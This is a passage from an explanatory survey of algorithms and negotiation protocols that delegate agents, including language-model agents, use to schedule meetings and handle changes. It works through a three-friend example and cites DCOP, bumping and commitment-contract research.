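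Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, study a similar process with language models. Each agent improves its own part of a shared solution, using a local objective corrected for effects on the other parts. A coordinator checks each proposal against the overall objective. In robot-routing tests, a team of three agents found collision-free plans in every run. Ilin and Richtárik also prove that the process converges towards the best solution, to within an error that depends on how accurate the corrections are. However, they assume that there are no traps like the one on Wednesday and that the coordinator can evaluate the overall objective exactly, which in the friends' case would mean having everyone's costs.

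In Max-Sum, agents repeatedly exchange tables with one number for each value of a single variable, so the messages stay small. Max-Sum finds the optimum if the links between variables and cost functions form no loops. If there are loops, an agent can receive the same cost again and count it more than once, and the messages may never stop changing.

The table compares the worst-case growth rates that Fioretto and colleagues give for each method. Here *n* is the number of variables, *d* the number of values each can take, *w* the induced width, *r* the number of rounds and *k* the largest number of neighbours.

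| Method | Guarantees the optimum | Number of messages | Size of largest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | Yes | *dⁿ* | *n* |
| DPOP | Yes | *n* | *dʷ* |
| DSA | No | *rnk* | Constant |
| Max-Sum | Only without loops | *rnk* | *d* |

Deng, Wang and An (2025) compared several local methods on 100 simulated scheduling problems in *GDBA Revisited*. Each problem had 90 people, 20 meetings and 20 time slots, and each person attended two meetings. A schedule incurred a cost when people did not have enough time to travel between their meetings. When no agent can improve the schedule, their own method adds temporary penalties to high-cost conflicts, which pushes the search towards other schedules. Its costs were 5.5% to 9.5% lower than those of Max-Sum with damping, which limits how quickly the messages change.

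The test did not include an exact method, so it is unclear how close any of these schedules came to the optimum. It also had no personal preferences like Ana's private reluctance about Wednesday. Each cost was the number of people who could not get from one meeting to the next.

### Assumptions that delegation breaks

Researchers developed most of these methods for teams. Fioretto and colleagues describe full cooperation as by far the most common assumption in the field, and Maheswaran and colleagues consider an organisation that wants to make the best use of its employees' time. Delegates work for different people, which makes the standard assumptions doubtful in at least four ways.

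The first is that everyone's preferences are available as numbers on a common scale. DPOP finds the best schedule for the table it receives, even if the table contains mistakes. Tuesday beats Wednesday by only 2, so if Ben's delegate has underestimated his cost for Tuesday by 3, DPOP picks Tuesday when Wednesday is better for the group. A better solver cannot fix this, so when the delegates' estimates are that uncertain, asking Ben one more question may help more than replacing a good local method with an exact one.

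The methods also rely on honest messages. Suppose Ben's delegate adds 3 to his cost for Tuesday and sends (veto, 8, 4, 2). Ana's delegate then calculates 10 for Tuesday and 9 for Wednesday, and picks Wednesday. Ben's actual cost falls by 3, while Ana's rises by 3 and Chloe's by 2. Ana's delegate cannot detect the misreport from the message, because it sees only the sum of Ben's and Chloe's costs. A later version, M-DPOP, uses payments to remove the incentive to lie.

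Even honest delegates may not share the goal of minimising the total. DPOP ends when the root sends down its choice, with no step for Ben's delegate to refuse. In a firm, a manager can tell Ben to accept Tuesday because it is best for the team, but among friends Ben has to agree that it is fair for him to take on 4 to save Ana 3 and Chloe 2. If the same table came up every week, minimising the total would give him the largest burden every time.

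Finally, the basic methods assume that the problem stays fixed while the agents solve it. If a client takes Chloe's Tuesday after her delegate has sent its table, that table is now wrong, and so are the tables that Ben's and Ana's delegates calculated from it. According to *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026), agents typically recompute the solution after every change. Zou and colleagues build some of this difficulty into CalBench, where new meetings arrive one at a time.

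### Giving language models an algorithm to follow

A language-model delegate could try to work out its own method of coordination, or it could follow one of the established algorithms. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested how much of an algorithm such agents should receive. Some teams got only a description of the task. Others also got one of the following:

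- descriptions in words of the algorithm's helper functions, such as how to choose a value to propose
- the same functions in pseudocode, a simplified form of program code
- the main procedure in pseudocode, without the helper functions
- the complete algorithm in pseudocode

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash in teams of 16 agents on 15 networks. Agents could send messages only to their neighbours. In graph colouring, each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours, much as two meetings that share a participant need different times. In matching, agents had to form pairs. In vertex cover, they had to choose a set of agents that included at least one of the two agents on every link.

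Each task had an easier version, which agents could solve using information from their neighbourhood, and a harder version that required coordination across the network. For the easier versions, the guidance came from a simple heuristic in which agents with higher priority decide first and the others adapt. For the harder ones, the researchers tried both this heuristic and a distributed backtracking search.

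The table gives some of Gemini's average errors on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is a perfect result. In colouring, for example, one conflict gives an error of 0.69 and three give 2.30.

| Guidance | Easier colouring, heuristic | Easier matching, heuristic | Three-colour problem, backtracking | Smallest vertex cover, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.35 | 2.90 |
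| Functions in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 3.15 | 4.23 |
| Functions in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 2.02 | 2.77 |
| Main procedure | 1.05 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.97 |
| Complete algorithm | 0.76 | 2.61 | 2.38 | 1.54 |

The clearest gain was in the easier colouring task, where helper functions in pseudocode reduced the error from 1.99 to 0.34. The improvement in matching was small compared with the variation between runs, and the complete algorithm made matching much worse. Backtracking produced mixed results. The complete algorithm helped most with finding the smallest vertex cover, but did not help with three colours. Guidance generally improved Llama's results but hardly changed Qwen's.

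Rachmut and colleagues conclude that agents do best with partial guidance from simple heuristics. That may hold only for models about as capable as the three they tested, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Those newer models may be better at following a long procedure exactly. The study also did not test whether guidance helps agents that act for different people, because all the agents in its tasks had a common goal and no private costs.

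The researchers also ran the algorithms as ordinary programs, without a language model. The program using the heuristic solved every instance of all three easier tasks, which no language-model team did. The program using backtracking sometimes did worse than Gemini, but only because the researchers gave it the same number of communication rounds as Gemini, which was too few to finish its search.

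If a problem is already a table, there is little reason to have a language model imitate DPOP when a program can run it. Rachmut and colleagues describe a separate line of work in which the language model interprets people's instructions and builds the constraints, and a conventional solver makes the decision. Ben's delegate could use a language model to turn "I'm with my father on Mondays" into a veto, and a few lines of code to add his row to Chloe's.

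## Reaching agreement by offers and refusals

When two people arrange a lunch, one might suggest Tuesday and the other Thursday, and they stop when they find a day that suits both. They rarely compare complete lists of how inconvenient each day would be. Agents can likewise exchange proposals and answers instead of running a joint search. This does not guarantee the optimal schedule, but it lets Ben's delegate refuse a proposal, which DPOP does not, and nobody has to rate days that no one proposes.

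Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, argue that negotiation suits meeting scheduling because people already settle meeting times this way, it needs no trusted central authority, and it lets participants reveal only what the others need to know. They count polling tools such as Doodle as single-round negotiations, which save time but give participants less privacy. For agents, they prefer a fixed protocol to open conversation because they expect open conversation to be less efficient.

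### Two protocols, step by step

CalBench includes several ordinary programs that schedule meetings without a language model. One uses incremental MAP (IMAP), in which every invitee sends a full cost list to the initiator, the agent responsible for arranging the meeting. MAP stands for "multiagent agreement problem", the term that Modi and Veloso, in *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem*, introduced for tasks in which agents must settle on the same value, such as a start time. As Zou and colleagues specify it, IMAP has four steps:

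1. The initiator asks every invitee for its costs.
2. Each invitee replies with its cost for every slot, or "infeasible" if it cannot move what is there to a free slot.
3. The initiator adds its own costs, discards every slot that is infeasible for anyone, and picks the one with the lowest total. If there is a tie, it picks the earliest.
4. It announces the slot, and all participants enter it in their calendars.

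When Ana's delegate initiates, Ben's delegate sends (veto, 4, 1, 0) and Chloe's sends (1, 1, 3, 2). Tuesday wins with a total of 7. The exchange takes six messages: two requests, two replies and two announcements. Ana's delegate now has both friends' complete rows.

IMAP finds the best slot for one meeting, which may not be best for the whole week. If Ana and Chloe's next meeting is possible only on Tuesday, it can't be scheduled, because IMAP has already filled that day and never moves a meeting once the participants have agreed on it.

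The other protocol, SD-MAP, proceeds slot by slot and uses no costs:

1. The initiator proposes the first slot in its calendar that its principal can make.
2. Each invitee answers "pending" if the slot is free or contains something movable, and "impossible" otherwise.
3. If every answer is "pending", the initiator confirms the slot and everyone enters it. If not, the initiator proposes the next slot.
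4. If no slots remain, the initiator reports failure.

Ana's delegate proposes Monday. Chloe's accepts, but Ben's refuses. Ana's delegate then proposes Tuesday, the other two accept, and Ana's confirms. This takes ten messages, four more than IMAP, but reveals much less. Ana's delegate learns that Chloe can come on Monday but Ben cannot, and that both can come on Tuesday. It learns nothing about their availability on Wednesday or Thursday.

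Suppose the difficulty of Tuesday for Ben were 8 instead of 4. Tuesday's total would rise to 11, so Wednesday would be better at 9. The delegates would still exchange the same ten messages and stop at Tuesday, because "pending" covers both a free afternoon and one that Ben could clear only with great difficulty.

A protocol can reduce this problem without asking each agent to rate every possible time. *Agent-based Meeting Scheduling* (Jennings and Jackson, 1995) describes a system in which each invitee bids a few of its best times, with a rating for each. The host averages the ratings for each time that appears in everyone's bids and accepts the time with the highest average if that average passes a threshold. If no time qualifies, the host asks for more bids.

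Suppose Ana's delegate hosts and requires an average cost of 3 or less. Ben's delegate first offers Thursday and Wednesday, while Chloe's offers Monday and Tuesday, so they have no day in common. Each then adds one more day, Tuesday for Ben and Thursday for Chloe. Ana has vetoed Thursday, and Tuesday's average is 11/3, which is too high. In the third round Chloe's delegate adds Wednesday, whose average is 3, and the host accepts it. The threshold has to suit the case, because at 4 the host would have accepted Tuesday in the second round, and at 2 it would have rejected every day.

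### How many slots to offer at once

Sandip Sen and Edmund Durfee studied such protocols formally in the 1990s, using probability calculations and simulations. *Adaptive surrogate agents* (Sen and Durfee, 1994) breaks a protocol into separate choices. The host can announce only its best time or several (three by default). Invitees can answer yes or no, or send alternatives. Agents can hold the times they have offered or leave them open to other meetings.

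One paper calculated how many rounds a host and two invitees would need to arrange a two-hour meeting. Their calendars had ten five-hour blocks, and the meeting could start at four possible times in each block.

| Calendars | One slot per round | Three slots per round | Emptiest blocks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest person hosts | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Least busy person hosts | 6.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
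| Busy periods differ | 10.7 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the host has one free starting time per block and the invitees have two and three, so any single offer succeeds with probability 2/4 × 3/4 = 37.5%. The second row uses the same three calendars but makes the least busy person the host. The average rises from 2.6 rounds to 6.7 because that person can offer many times that the busiest cannot accept. Letting the busiest person make the offers therefore helps. If that is impossible, Sen and Durfee recommend that a much busier invitee reply with alternatives, which lets the host skip times that would fail.

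In the last column, the invitees first report how much free time they have in each block, and the host starts with the block where a match is most likely. This uses a round, but helps when people are busy at different times. The chance of failure was the same for every strategy, at 0.9% in the first two rows and 0.4% in the third, because they all eventually search the same calendars and differ only in how soon they find a common time. The calculation treats free times as random, which is optimistic for colleagues who all keep the same mornings clear.

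Offering more slots saves rounds but reveals more of the host's calendar. Another protocol in CalBench, the distributed score-based multi-round mechanism (DSM), has the initiator weigh these effects. If each slot suits everyone with probability *p*, an offer of *L* slots contains at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴸ*. In a simplified version of the calculation, with a penalty of 1 for each slot revealed and 10 for a failed round, the initiator chooses the *L* that minimises *L* + 10(1 − *p*)*ᴸ*. At *p* = 37.5%, the result is 7.3 for one slot, 5.9 for two, 5.4 for three and 5.5 for four, so it should offer three. If the penalty for revealing a slot were 3, it should offer only one.

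The order in which agents try slots also affects which later meetings will fit. *Unsupervised Surrogate Agents and Search Bias Change in Flexible Distributed Scheduling* (Sen and Durfee, 1995) simulated ten agents with 14-day calendars of nine hours a day. Starting with the emptiest days took the fewest rounds but required far more communication, because every invitee reported on all 14 days. When the requested meetings would fill roughly 65% to 95% of each calendar, it also left more meeting hours unscheduled than taking the earliest free slot did, because spreading meetings out broke the free time into pieces too short for long meetings. However, taking the earliest slot left little room for urgent meetings at short notice.

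### Concessions and the zone of possible agreement

A delegate that insists on its principal's favourite day often gets no meeting. A *concession strategy* is a rule for how quickly a delegate settles for less. Suppose each friend's delegate accepts any day whose inconvenience to that friend is within a set limit, and all three delegates raise their limits by 1 per round.

| Limit | Ana accepts | Ben accepts | Chloe accepts | Common day |
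|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon | Wed, Thu | Mon, Tue | None |
| 2 | Mon, Tue | Wed, Thu | Mon, Tue, Thu | None |
| 3 | Mon, Tue | Wed, Thu | All | None |
| 4 | Mon, Tue | Tue, Wed, Thu | All | Tuesday |

When the delegates concede equally, they find the day on which the worst-off person has the lowest cost. In this example, that day also has the lowest total cost, but this isn't always so. If Ben's delegate stops conceding at 3 while Ana's continues to 5, they agree on Wednesday instead, and Ben's cost falls from 4 to 1. As long as the others keep conceding, a delegate gains by holding out. If Ana's delegate also stops, at 4, the three reach no agreement even though two days are possible for everyone.

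In Garrido and Sycara's *Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling* (1996), one agent proposes a time, and if any others object, one of them relaxes its own constraints and makes the next proposal. This protocol simplifies an earlier one from Sycara and Liu's *Distributed Meeting Scheduling* (1994). Each agent scores possible times by how close they are to its principal's preferred date, starting time and length, weighted by how much each matters. After Ben's delegate refuses Monday, it would have to suggest another day, perhaps Thursday. Ana's delegate would then refuse Thursday and have to suggest another day.

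Garrido and Sycara tested three agents with calendars of three days and three hours a day. When the agents had different preferences and kept them private, sharing only part of their calendars generally led to fewer proposals than sharing full calendars, and the agreed meeting was only slightly worse. One reason is that agents that shared full calendars kept proposing alternatives until none were left. Agents that shared both their calendars and their preferences could find the best time at once. The test was easy, though, because two of the three calendars were always empty, and all the agents reported honestly and preferred conceding to having no meeting.

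The *zone of possible agreement* is the set of outcomes that every participant would rather accept than have no deal. Its size depends on how bad it would be not to meet. If each friend would lose 6 by not meeting, the zone contains Tuesday and Wednesday. If Ben would lose only 3 and Ana only 4, Ben would rather skip the meeting than come on Tuesday, and Ana would rather skip it than come on Wednesday. The zone is then empty, and no concession strategy should produce an agreement.

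The group would nonetheless benefit from meeting on Tuesday, with a total cost of 7 instead of the 13 (3 + 4 + 6) without a meeting. Compared with not meeting, Tuesday leaves Ben worse off by 1 and Ana better off by 2. If Ana offered to meet near Ben's office, and this lowered his cost by more than 1 and raised hers by less than 2, both would prefer Tuesday to no meeting. In an example from Renting and colleagues, an organiser opens up two earlier slots by shortening the meeting. Jennings and Jackson's host also changes the length, the range of dates or the list of invitees when the bids run out. A delegate can make such changes only if it has some information about which ones its principal would accept.

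### When everyone can veto

The larger a group is, the less likely it is to have a time slot that suits everyone. Suppose each person can make any given slot with probability 70%, independently of the others. A slot then has a 34% chance of suiting everyone in a group of three, but only a 3% chance in a group of ten. With 20 slots to choose from, a group of three almost always has at least one that works, while a group of ten has none 56% of the time.

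In *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, Crawford and Veloso (2004) simulated 20 agents arranging 20 new meetings, one of which included everybody. The number of messages stayed about the same when the agents started with 100 or fewer meetings in their calendars. It rose sharply at 120, when the agents could no longer fit in the larger meetings without moving others, and the 20-person meeting accounted for most of the extra messages. *Integrating Meeting and Individual Events Scheduling* also assumes that a meeting needs every participant. Its negotiations can end without agreement because any change to the participants' other plans would leave at least one of them worse off.

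Requiring only eight of the ten people to attend raises the chance that a given slot works from 3% to 38%. But someone then has to decide who can be absent. Renting and colleagues note that this is easiest when the organiser decides and hardest when the participants have to agree among themselves.

A mediator can help when a possible slot exists but the delegates won't concede enough to agree on it. The mediator in *MASBench* (2026), a test for teams of language-model agents, only reads the public conversation after each round and determines whether the agents have reached a consensus. A stronger mediator could collect everyone's limits in private and announce a day that meets them all. Ana's delegate could then tell the mediator that Wednesday is acceptable without giving Ben's delegate a reason to insist on it. This mediator would need everyone's trust, and if no day met all the limits,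 it could only suggest a different kind of meeting.

A deadline gives the delegates a reason to stop refusing, but it also gives power to whoever makes the last offer. Suppose again that having no meeting has a cost of 6 for each friend. If Ben's delegate has the last offer, it can propose Wednesday, and Ana's should accept a cost of 5 to avoid 6. If Ana's delegate has the last offer, it can propose Tuesday, and Ben's should accept a cost of 4. The deadline has these effects only if it is real, because delegates that can start again the next morning lose little by refusing the last offer.

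Tests of language models use deadlines too. CalBench's main runs allow 15 turns of discussion per meeting, and on the last turn each agent is told not to ask open-ended questions. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two assistants have eight slots and a limited number of turns. Each principal asks for a time when the other is already busy, and only one slot is free for both. If the assistants do not settle on the same slot before the turns run out, there is no meeting.

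### Holding a slot while waiting

Negotiations overlap. While Ana's delegate waits for her friends to answer about Tuesday, a supplier's agent may ask for the same day. If the delegate has left Tuesday open, it can offer the day to both and get two acceptances. If it has held Tuesday for the friends, it has to turn the supplier away, and the day may stay empty if the friends refuse it.

Let *p* be the chance that the friends accept and *q* the chance that the supplier does. Leaving the day open leads to a double booking with probability *pq*. Holding it wastes the day with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. If the two results are equally bad, the delegate should hold the day when *p* is above one half. If a double booking is twice as bad, the threshold falls to one third.

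Sen and Durfee likewise advise agents to hold a slot when a single offer is likely to succeed, with two exceptions. If many other slots would do and many negotiations are competing for this part of the calendar, the agent should leave even a promising slot open. If there are few alternatives and little competition, it should hold even an unpromising one.

Holds add up quickly when hosts offer several slots. If ten people each hold three one-hour slots for the same one-hour meeting, they block 30 hours of calendar time, and the meeting will use at most 10 of them.

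Several protocols therefore separate weak commitments from strong ones. In Jennings and Jackson's system, an invitee tentatively commits to every meeting time it offers. The commitment makes that time less attractive for other meetings, but a firm commitment or a more important tentative one can replace it. The host has to ask for confirmation before the meeting is final, because an invitee may have committed the time to another meeting since offering it.

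In Crawford and Veloso's scheme, agents give meeting times one of four labels. An agent can mark a time as "possible" for any number of meetings at once, but as "pending" for only one. A time becomes "confirmed" after everyone has marked it as pending, and an agent marks it "impossible" to withdraw a request or cancel a meeting. The limit on pending times prevents an agent from promising the same hour twice, but two agents can still block each other. Suppose Ana's agent has marked an hour on Tuesday as pending for one meeting, Ben's agent has marked the same hour as pending for another, and each asks the other to accept its meeting. Both have to refuse, and the hour may stay empty although Ana and Ben were both free. If the agents waited instead of refusing, they could wait forever.

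Time limits keep agents from waiting indefinitely. Crawford and Veloso suggest an initiator repeat an unanswered request and eventually assume the other agent is out of service. Renting and colleagues allow conditional answers, such as a "yes" that is valid only if the group agrees by a certain time, or one that still needs the principal's approval. The expiry time has to allow for how long people take to respond. Users of Electric Elves took about an hour on average to answer on a handheld device, so a ten-minute hold would often run out before the delegate had its principal's answer.

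## Changing an agreement when constraints change

Ana, Ben and Chloe have agreed on Tuesday. Then Ana's employer sends her to a trade fair that day, so she now has to veto Tuesday. Monday is still impossible for Ben, and Thursday is still impossible for Ana, so only Wednesday remains.

| | Tuesday, as agreed | Wednesday | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Chloe | 1 | 3 | +2 |
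| **Total** | 7 | 9 | +2 |

The total rises by only 2, but Ben gains from the change and Chloe loses, although neither caused it. Wednesday may also be taken by now, because Ben's delegate had no reason to keep it free once everyone had confirmed Tuesday. If the delegate has since promised Wednesday to someone else, no slot is left, and the friends can meet only if Ben breaks that other agreement.

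Other changes leave more choice. If Tuesday becomes worse for Chloe, going from 1 to 4, the total for Tuesday rises to 10. The friends could move to Wednesday, where the total is 9, or keep Tuesday. If a more important meeting comes up for Ana on Tuesday, that day is still possible, but her delegate has to decide which of the two meetings to hold then. Moving an agreed meeting to make room for another is called *bumping*.

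### Which meeting should move

Modi and Veloso studied bumping with a protocol that tries one slot at a time. If another meeting already fills the slot, an invitee's agent needs a rule for choosing between the two. They compared four:

- always accept, and reschedule the old meeting
- never accept
- accept if the old meeting has fewer participants than the new one
- accept if the old meeting is easier to reschedule than the new one

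The last rule, which they call scheduling difficulty (SD), uses the fraction of each person's calendar that is already full. If two participants' calendars are 90% and 40% full, a random slot is free for both with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. For two people with half-full calendars, the figure is 25%. The second pair's meeting is easier to reschedule, so it should make way for the first pair's. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but Modi and Veloso's explanation leaves no doubt about which meeting they meant to move.)

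A bumped meeting needs a new slot, and may bump others to get it. Under the rule that counts participants, a meeting can bump only smaller ones, so the chain must end. If every meeting has at least two people, a new four-person meeting can bump at most three three-person meetings, one for each invitee. Each of those can bump at most two meetings of two people, so the maximum is 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 bumped meetings. For a ten-person meeting, the same calculation gives 623,529, which is too large a limit to be useful.

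Modi and Veloso simulated an organisation of 32 people in four ranks. Each person's calendar had 50 slots and was 90%, 70%, 50% or 30% full, depending on rank. They ran the simulation 500 times for each rule. In each run, the agents had to schedule a new four-person meeting and reschedule any meetings they bumped.

| Rule | Failed runs | Average rounds | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bump | 77% | 300 | 2,843 |
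| Never bump | About half | 13 | 80 |
| Bump the meeting with fewer participants | 28% | 9.6 | 38 |
| Bump the meeting that is easier to reschedule | 2% | 10.4 | 49 |

When the agents always bumped existing meetings, most runs displaced more than 16 of them, and every failure came from running out of time. Using the difficulty rule instead of counting participants reduced failures from 28% to 2%, but required a few more messages and slightly more bumps.

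That is a large improvement, but applying the rule requires knowing how full other people's calendars are. Colleagues who share their free and busy hours have this information, but Ana's delegate probably doesn't have it for Ben's other friends. The rule also ignores importance, so it would move a job interview between two people with empty calendars to make room for a routine meeting of four busy directors. In an organisation like the simulated one, where senior staff have the fullest calendars, it would move junior staff's meetings most often.

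Zou and colleagues include a version of this rule in SD-MAP, the protocol in which agents answer only "pending" or "impossible". An agent can answer "pending" for a slot that contains an agreed meeting if that meeting is easier to reschedule than the new one. It then asks the initiator of the old meeting to find another slot, and the initiator repeats the cycle of proposals and answers with everyone affected. If they find no slot, the old meeting goes back to its earlier time.

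SD-MAP placed only 62% to 63% of CalBench's meetings, but this is not evidence against the difficulty rule. Zou and colleagues gave every agent the same difficulty, so the rule only counted participants. Every meeting in these runs had three, so the rule treated them all as equally hard to move.

### Solving the problem again

Bumping rules repair one conflict at a time, but a solver can instead treat a change as a new problem. A *dynamic DCOP* is a sequence of ordinary DCOPs, *D*₁ to *D_T*, one for each period. The agents, variables and cost functions can differ between periods. As Fioretto and colleagues define it, the agents together know the whole current problem but not what will change later.

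Much of the earlier work in DPOP is still valid after a change, so the delegates don't have to run it again from the start. Petcu and Faltings (2005), in *Superstabilizing, Fault-containing Multiagent Combinatorial Optimization*, describe S-DPOP, a version in which each agent stores the tables it has received and recalculates only what a change affects. In the friends' chain, Ana's delegate is at the root and still has the table (veto, 5, 4, 2) from Ben's delegate. When Ana loses Tuesday, her delegate adds her new costs, gets (veto, veto, 9, veto) and sends "Wednesday" down the chain. This takes two messages instead of four. If Chloe had lost Tuesday, the repair would have taken all four messages, because her delegate would have had to send a new table up from the bottom.

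Two refinements keep small changes from spreading. First, an agent sends a new table only if it differs from the last one it sent. Second, before comparing the two tables, the agent subtracts each table's lowest number from all its entries, because only the differences between days affect the choice. Suppose Chloe's whole week becomes busier and her numbers for the four days rise from (1, 1, 3, 2) to (2, 2, 4, 3). Both rows reduce to (0, 0, 2, 1), so her delegate sends nothing.

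Petcu and Faltings also have the agents keep the old schedule until the new one is complete. Some search methods try out values as they run, so people who followed the agents' current choices would see their meetings move repeatedly. In S-DPOP, the agents first send tables up the tree and change their values only when the new choice comes back down. They can all switch at the same moment if each agent waits for the choice to reach the bottom of the tree. This is a good rule for delegates when a change is voluntary. Ana's delegate, for example, should not release Tuesday until the others have confirmed Wednesday. The rule helps less after a veto, because the old agreement is already impossible.

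In their largest test, with 200 people and 101 meetings, Petcu and Faltings changed 27 preferences at once. The agents reached the new optimum in 48 steps, half the 96 cycles that DPOP took for a problem of that size. With 30 people, they needed 15 steps after five changes. These figures measure the agents' work but not how many meetings moved, which the 200 people would have noticed.

The methods also assume that agents learn of changes at once. SamadiDana and Mailler point out that when a problem changes quickly and messages are slow, agents end up solving it with old information. Calendars change slowly by a computer's standards, but a delegate that waits an hour for its principal's answer may well be working from out-of-date information too.

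Sometimes the sensible response to a change is to do nothing. In *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations*, each agent decides whether to replan by calculating the effort it would need, multiplying that by the number of agents in its neighbourhood, and comparing the result with a deliberately generous estimate of the benefit. Assuming that every agent would need the same effort is reasonable for satellites of similar design, but it would be risky for the three friends, since a change that is easy for Ana may be hard for Chloe.

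### Putting a price on change

A new optimal schedule can be very different from the old one but only slightly better. People have booked trains and arranged childcare around the old schedule, so the solver should penalize changes to it. Petcu and Faltings (2007), in *Optimal solution stability in dynamic, distributed constraint optimization*, do this with *stability constraints*, which add a penalty for moving away from a solution already in use. The penalty can vary over time. For example, it can be higher for moving a dinner on the day itself than a month ahead.

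Hoang, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, combine a switching cost with predictions about what will change. Their agents choose a whole sequence of schedules, *x*₀ to *xₕ*, in advance. Written for costs instead of utilities, they minimise

Σ *γᵗ* × [*Cₜ*(*xₜ*) + *c* × Δ(*xₜ*, *xₜ*₊₁)] + *R*(*xₕ*)

where the sum runs from *t* = 0 to *h* − 1. *Cₜ* is the expected cost of the schedule in period *t*, given the probabilities of the possible changes. Δ measures how much the schedule changes between periods, for example by counting the calendar entries that move, and *c* is the cost of each unit of change. The discount factor *γ*, at most 1, gives later periods less weight. *R* covers period *h* and everything after it, during which the schedule stays fixed.

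Suppose Tuesday's total has risen to 10 and Wednesday's is 9. If moving each of the three calendar entries adds 1, changing days adds 3 and saves 1, so the friends should stay with Tuesday. If they meet every week, they save 1 each week, which offsets the 3 after three weeks (with *γ* = 1).

The same reasoning can affect the original choice. Suppose that, before the friends agree, Ana's delegate puts the probability of the trade fair at *p*. Choosing Tuesday then has an expected total of 7(1 − *p*) + 12*p*, because a later move to Wednesday would bring the total to 9 for the day plus 3 for the change. This is lower than Wednesday's 9 if *p* is below 40%. If there is also an even chance that Ben will no longer be free on Wednesday by then, and having no meeting counts as 6 for each friend, the threshold falls to 25%. A delegate that knows of a likely conflict should take it into account before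 it agrees, even if it doesn't tell the others why.

Hoang and colleagues tested their methods on simulated meeting problems with five possible starting times. The versions that used DPOP to solve each period exactly, one after another, found a workable schedule every time and took about 17 seconds with ten agents. With ten agents, the versions without DPOP almost never found one.

The researchers also compared planning ahead with reacting to each change. A reactive agent can use what has actually happened, but it has to keep following the old schedule while it works out a new one, and it may choose a schedule that suits the present but soon needs changing again. Reacting did best when the penalty for switching schedules was small and the problem stayed the same for long periods. Planning ahead improved relative to reacting as the penalty grew or changes came faster. Changes in these tests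 came only two to four seconds apart, so for calendars the switching penalty probably matters more than how fast the agent finds a new schedule.

Planning ahead also requires accurate probabilities. Hoang and colleagues' agents know how likely each change is. A delegate may be able to estimate from Ana's calendar how often her Tuesday plans fall through, but it can learn little from the calendar about the chance of a trade fair she has never attended.

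### Paying to withdraw

The switching cost above treats the friends as a team that wants the lowest total. Delegates of different people also need to settle who may break an agreement and who pays for it. One solution, which economists call a *contingency contract*, is to write the possible events into the agreement, such as "Tuesday, or Wednesday if Ana has to attend the fair." *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes three problems with such contracts. The parties often can't list everything that might happen, the number of combinations grows too fast, and a party may lie about an event that only it observes.

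Sandholm and Lesser, in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, had earlier proposed a simpler device, the *leveled commitment contract*. Either party can withdraw at any time and for any reason, without having to prove it, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A penalty of zero lets either party leave freely, and a very high one makes the contract binding.

The right to withdraw can also help the party that doesn't use it. Suppose Chloe hires Ben's van for Saturday for 50. The van is worth 70 to her, and she has no alternative. There is a 20% chance that someone else will later offer Ben 200 for that day. The table shows how much each of them gains on average at different penalties for withdrawing.

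| Penalty | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 18 |
| 60 | 68 | 28 |
| 160, or no right to withdraw | 50 | 20 |

With a withdrawal penalty of 60, Ben takes the better offer and keeps 140 after paying Chloe. She receives 60, which is more than the 20 she would have gained from the van. Any penalty between 20 and 150 leaves both better off than a binding contract would. Chloe loses if Ben withdraws when the penalty is below 20, and Ben never withdraws when it is above 150.

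The right to withdraw can also make a deal possible. If the chance of the 200 offer were 40%, Ben would expect 80 from waiting for it. Chloe would never pay more than 70, so they could not agree on a binding price. If Ben could instead withdraw by paying a penalty of 60, then at a price of 50 he would expect 86 and Chloe 36, so both should accept.

The example doesn't involve strategy because only Ben has a reason to withdraw. If both parties have found something better, each may wait for the other to withdraw and pay the penalty, and they may end up keeping a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser prove that leveled commitment can still raise both parties' expected gains when they behave this way. Their model assumes two parties who care only about average gains and know the odds of each other's outside offers, which most delegates would not know. A single withdrawal can also do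 more harm than good. If the penalty is 10 and someone offers Ben 65 for the van, he gains 5 by withdrawing and Chloe loses 10.

Penalties are harder to set for a group meeting. If the trade fair is compulsory, a penalty can't free Ana's Tuesday, though it could compensate Chloe for being 2 worse off on Wednesday. If Ana has a choice, for instance because a client would like to see her on Tuesday, a penalty can improve her decision about whether to withdraw. To match the group's interest, the penalty should equal the net loss to the others. Moving to Wednesday leaves Chloe 2 worse off but Ben 3 better off, so they gain 1 overall and the penalty should be zero. If Ben is no longer free on Wednesday, Ana's withdrawal means there is no meeting. If having no meeting has a cost of 6 for each person, Ben would be 2 worse off than on Tuesday and Chloe 5 worse off, so the penalty should be 7.

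A fixed penalty cannot be right in both cases. Sandholm and Lesser note that a penalty could rise over time or depend on other events, although they analyse only fixed ones. In a later model that Lesser (2011) co-wrote, the agents negotiate the penalty along with the price. Friends are unlikely to charge each other for moving a dinner, but their agents could record who had caused changes and who had been inconvenienced by them, and use that record to decide who gives way next time.

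### Language models and changing constraints

Language-model delegates could handle some of this more flexibly than the older programs. Ana's delegate could explain that she has lost Tuesday, apologise to Chloe and ask whether Ben's new Wednesday appointment can move. There is little evidence on how well they do this.

CalBench covers part of the problem, since its meetings arrive one at a time and a later one can displace an earlier one. Zou and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for each participant whose calendar entry for an earlier meeting moves, and in some tasks the total is lower than the penalty for moving an errand. The agents then have to contact people outside the new meeting.

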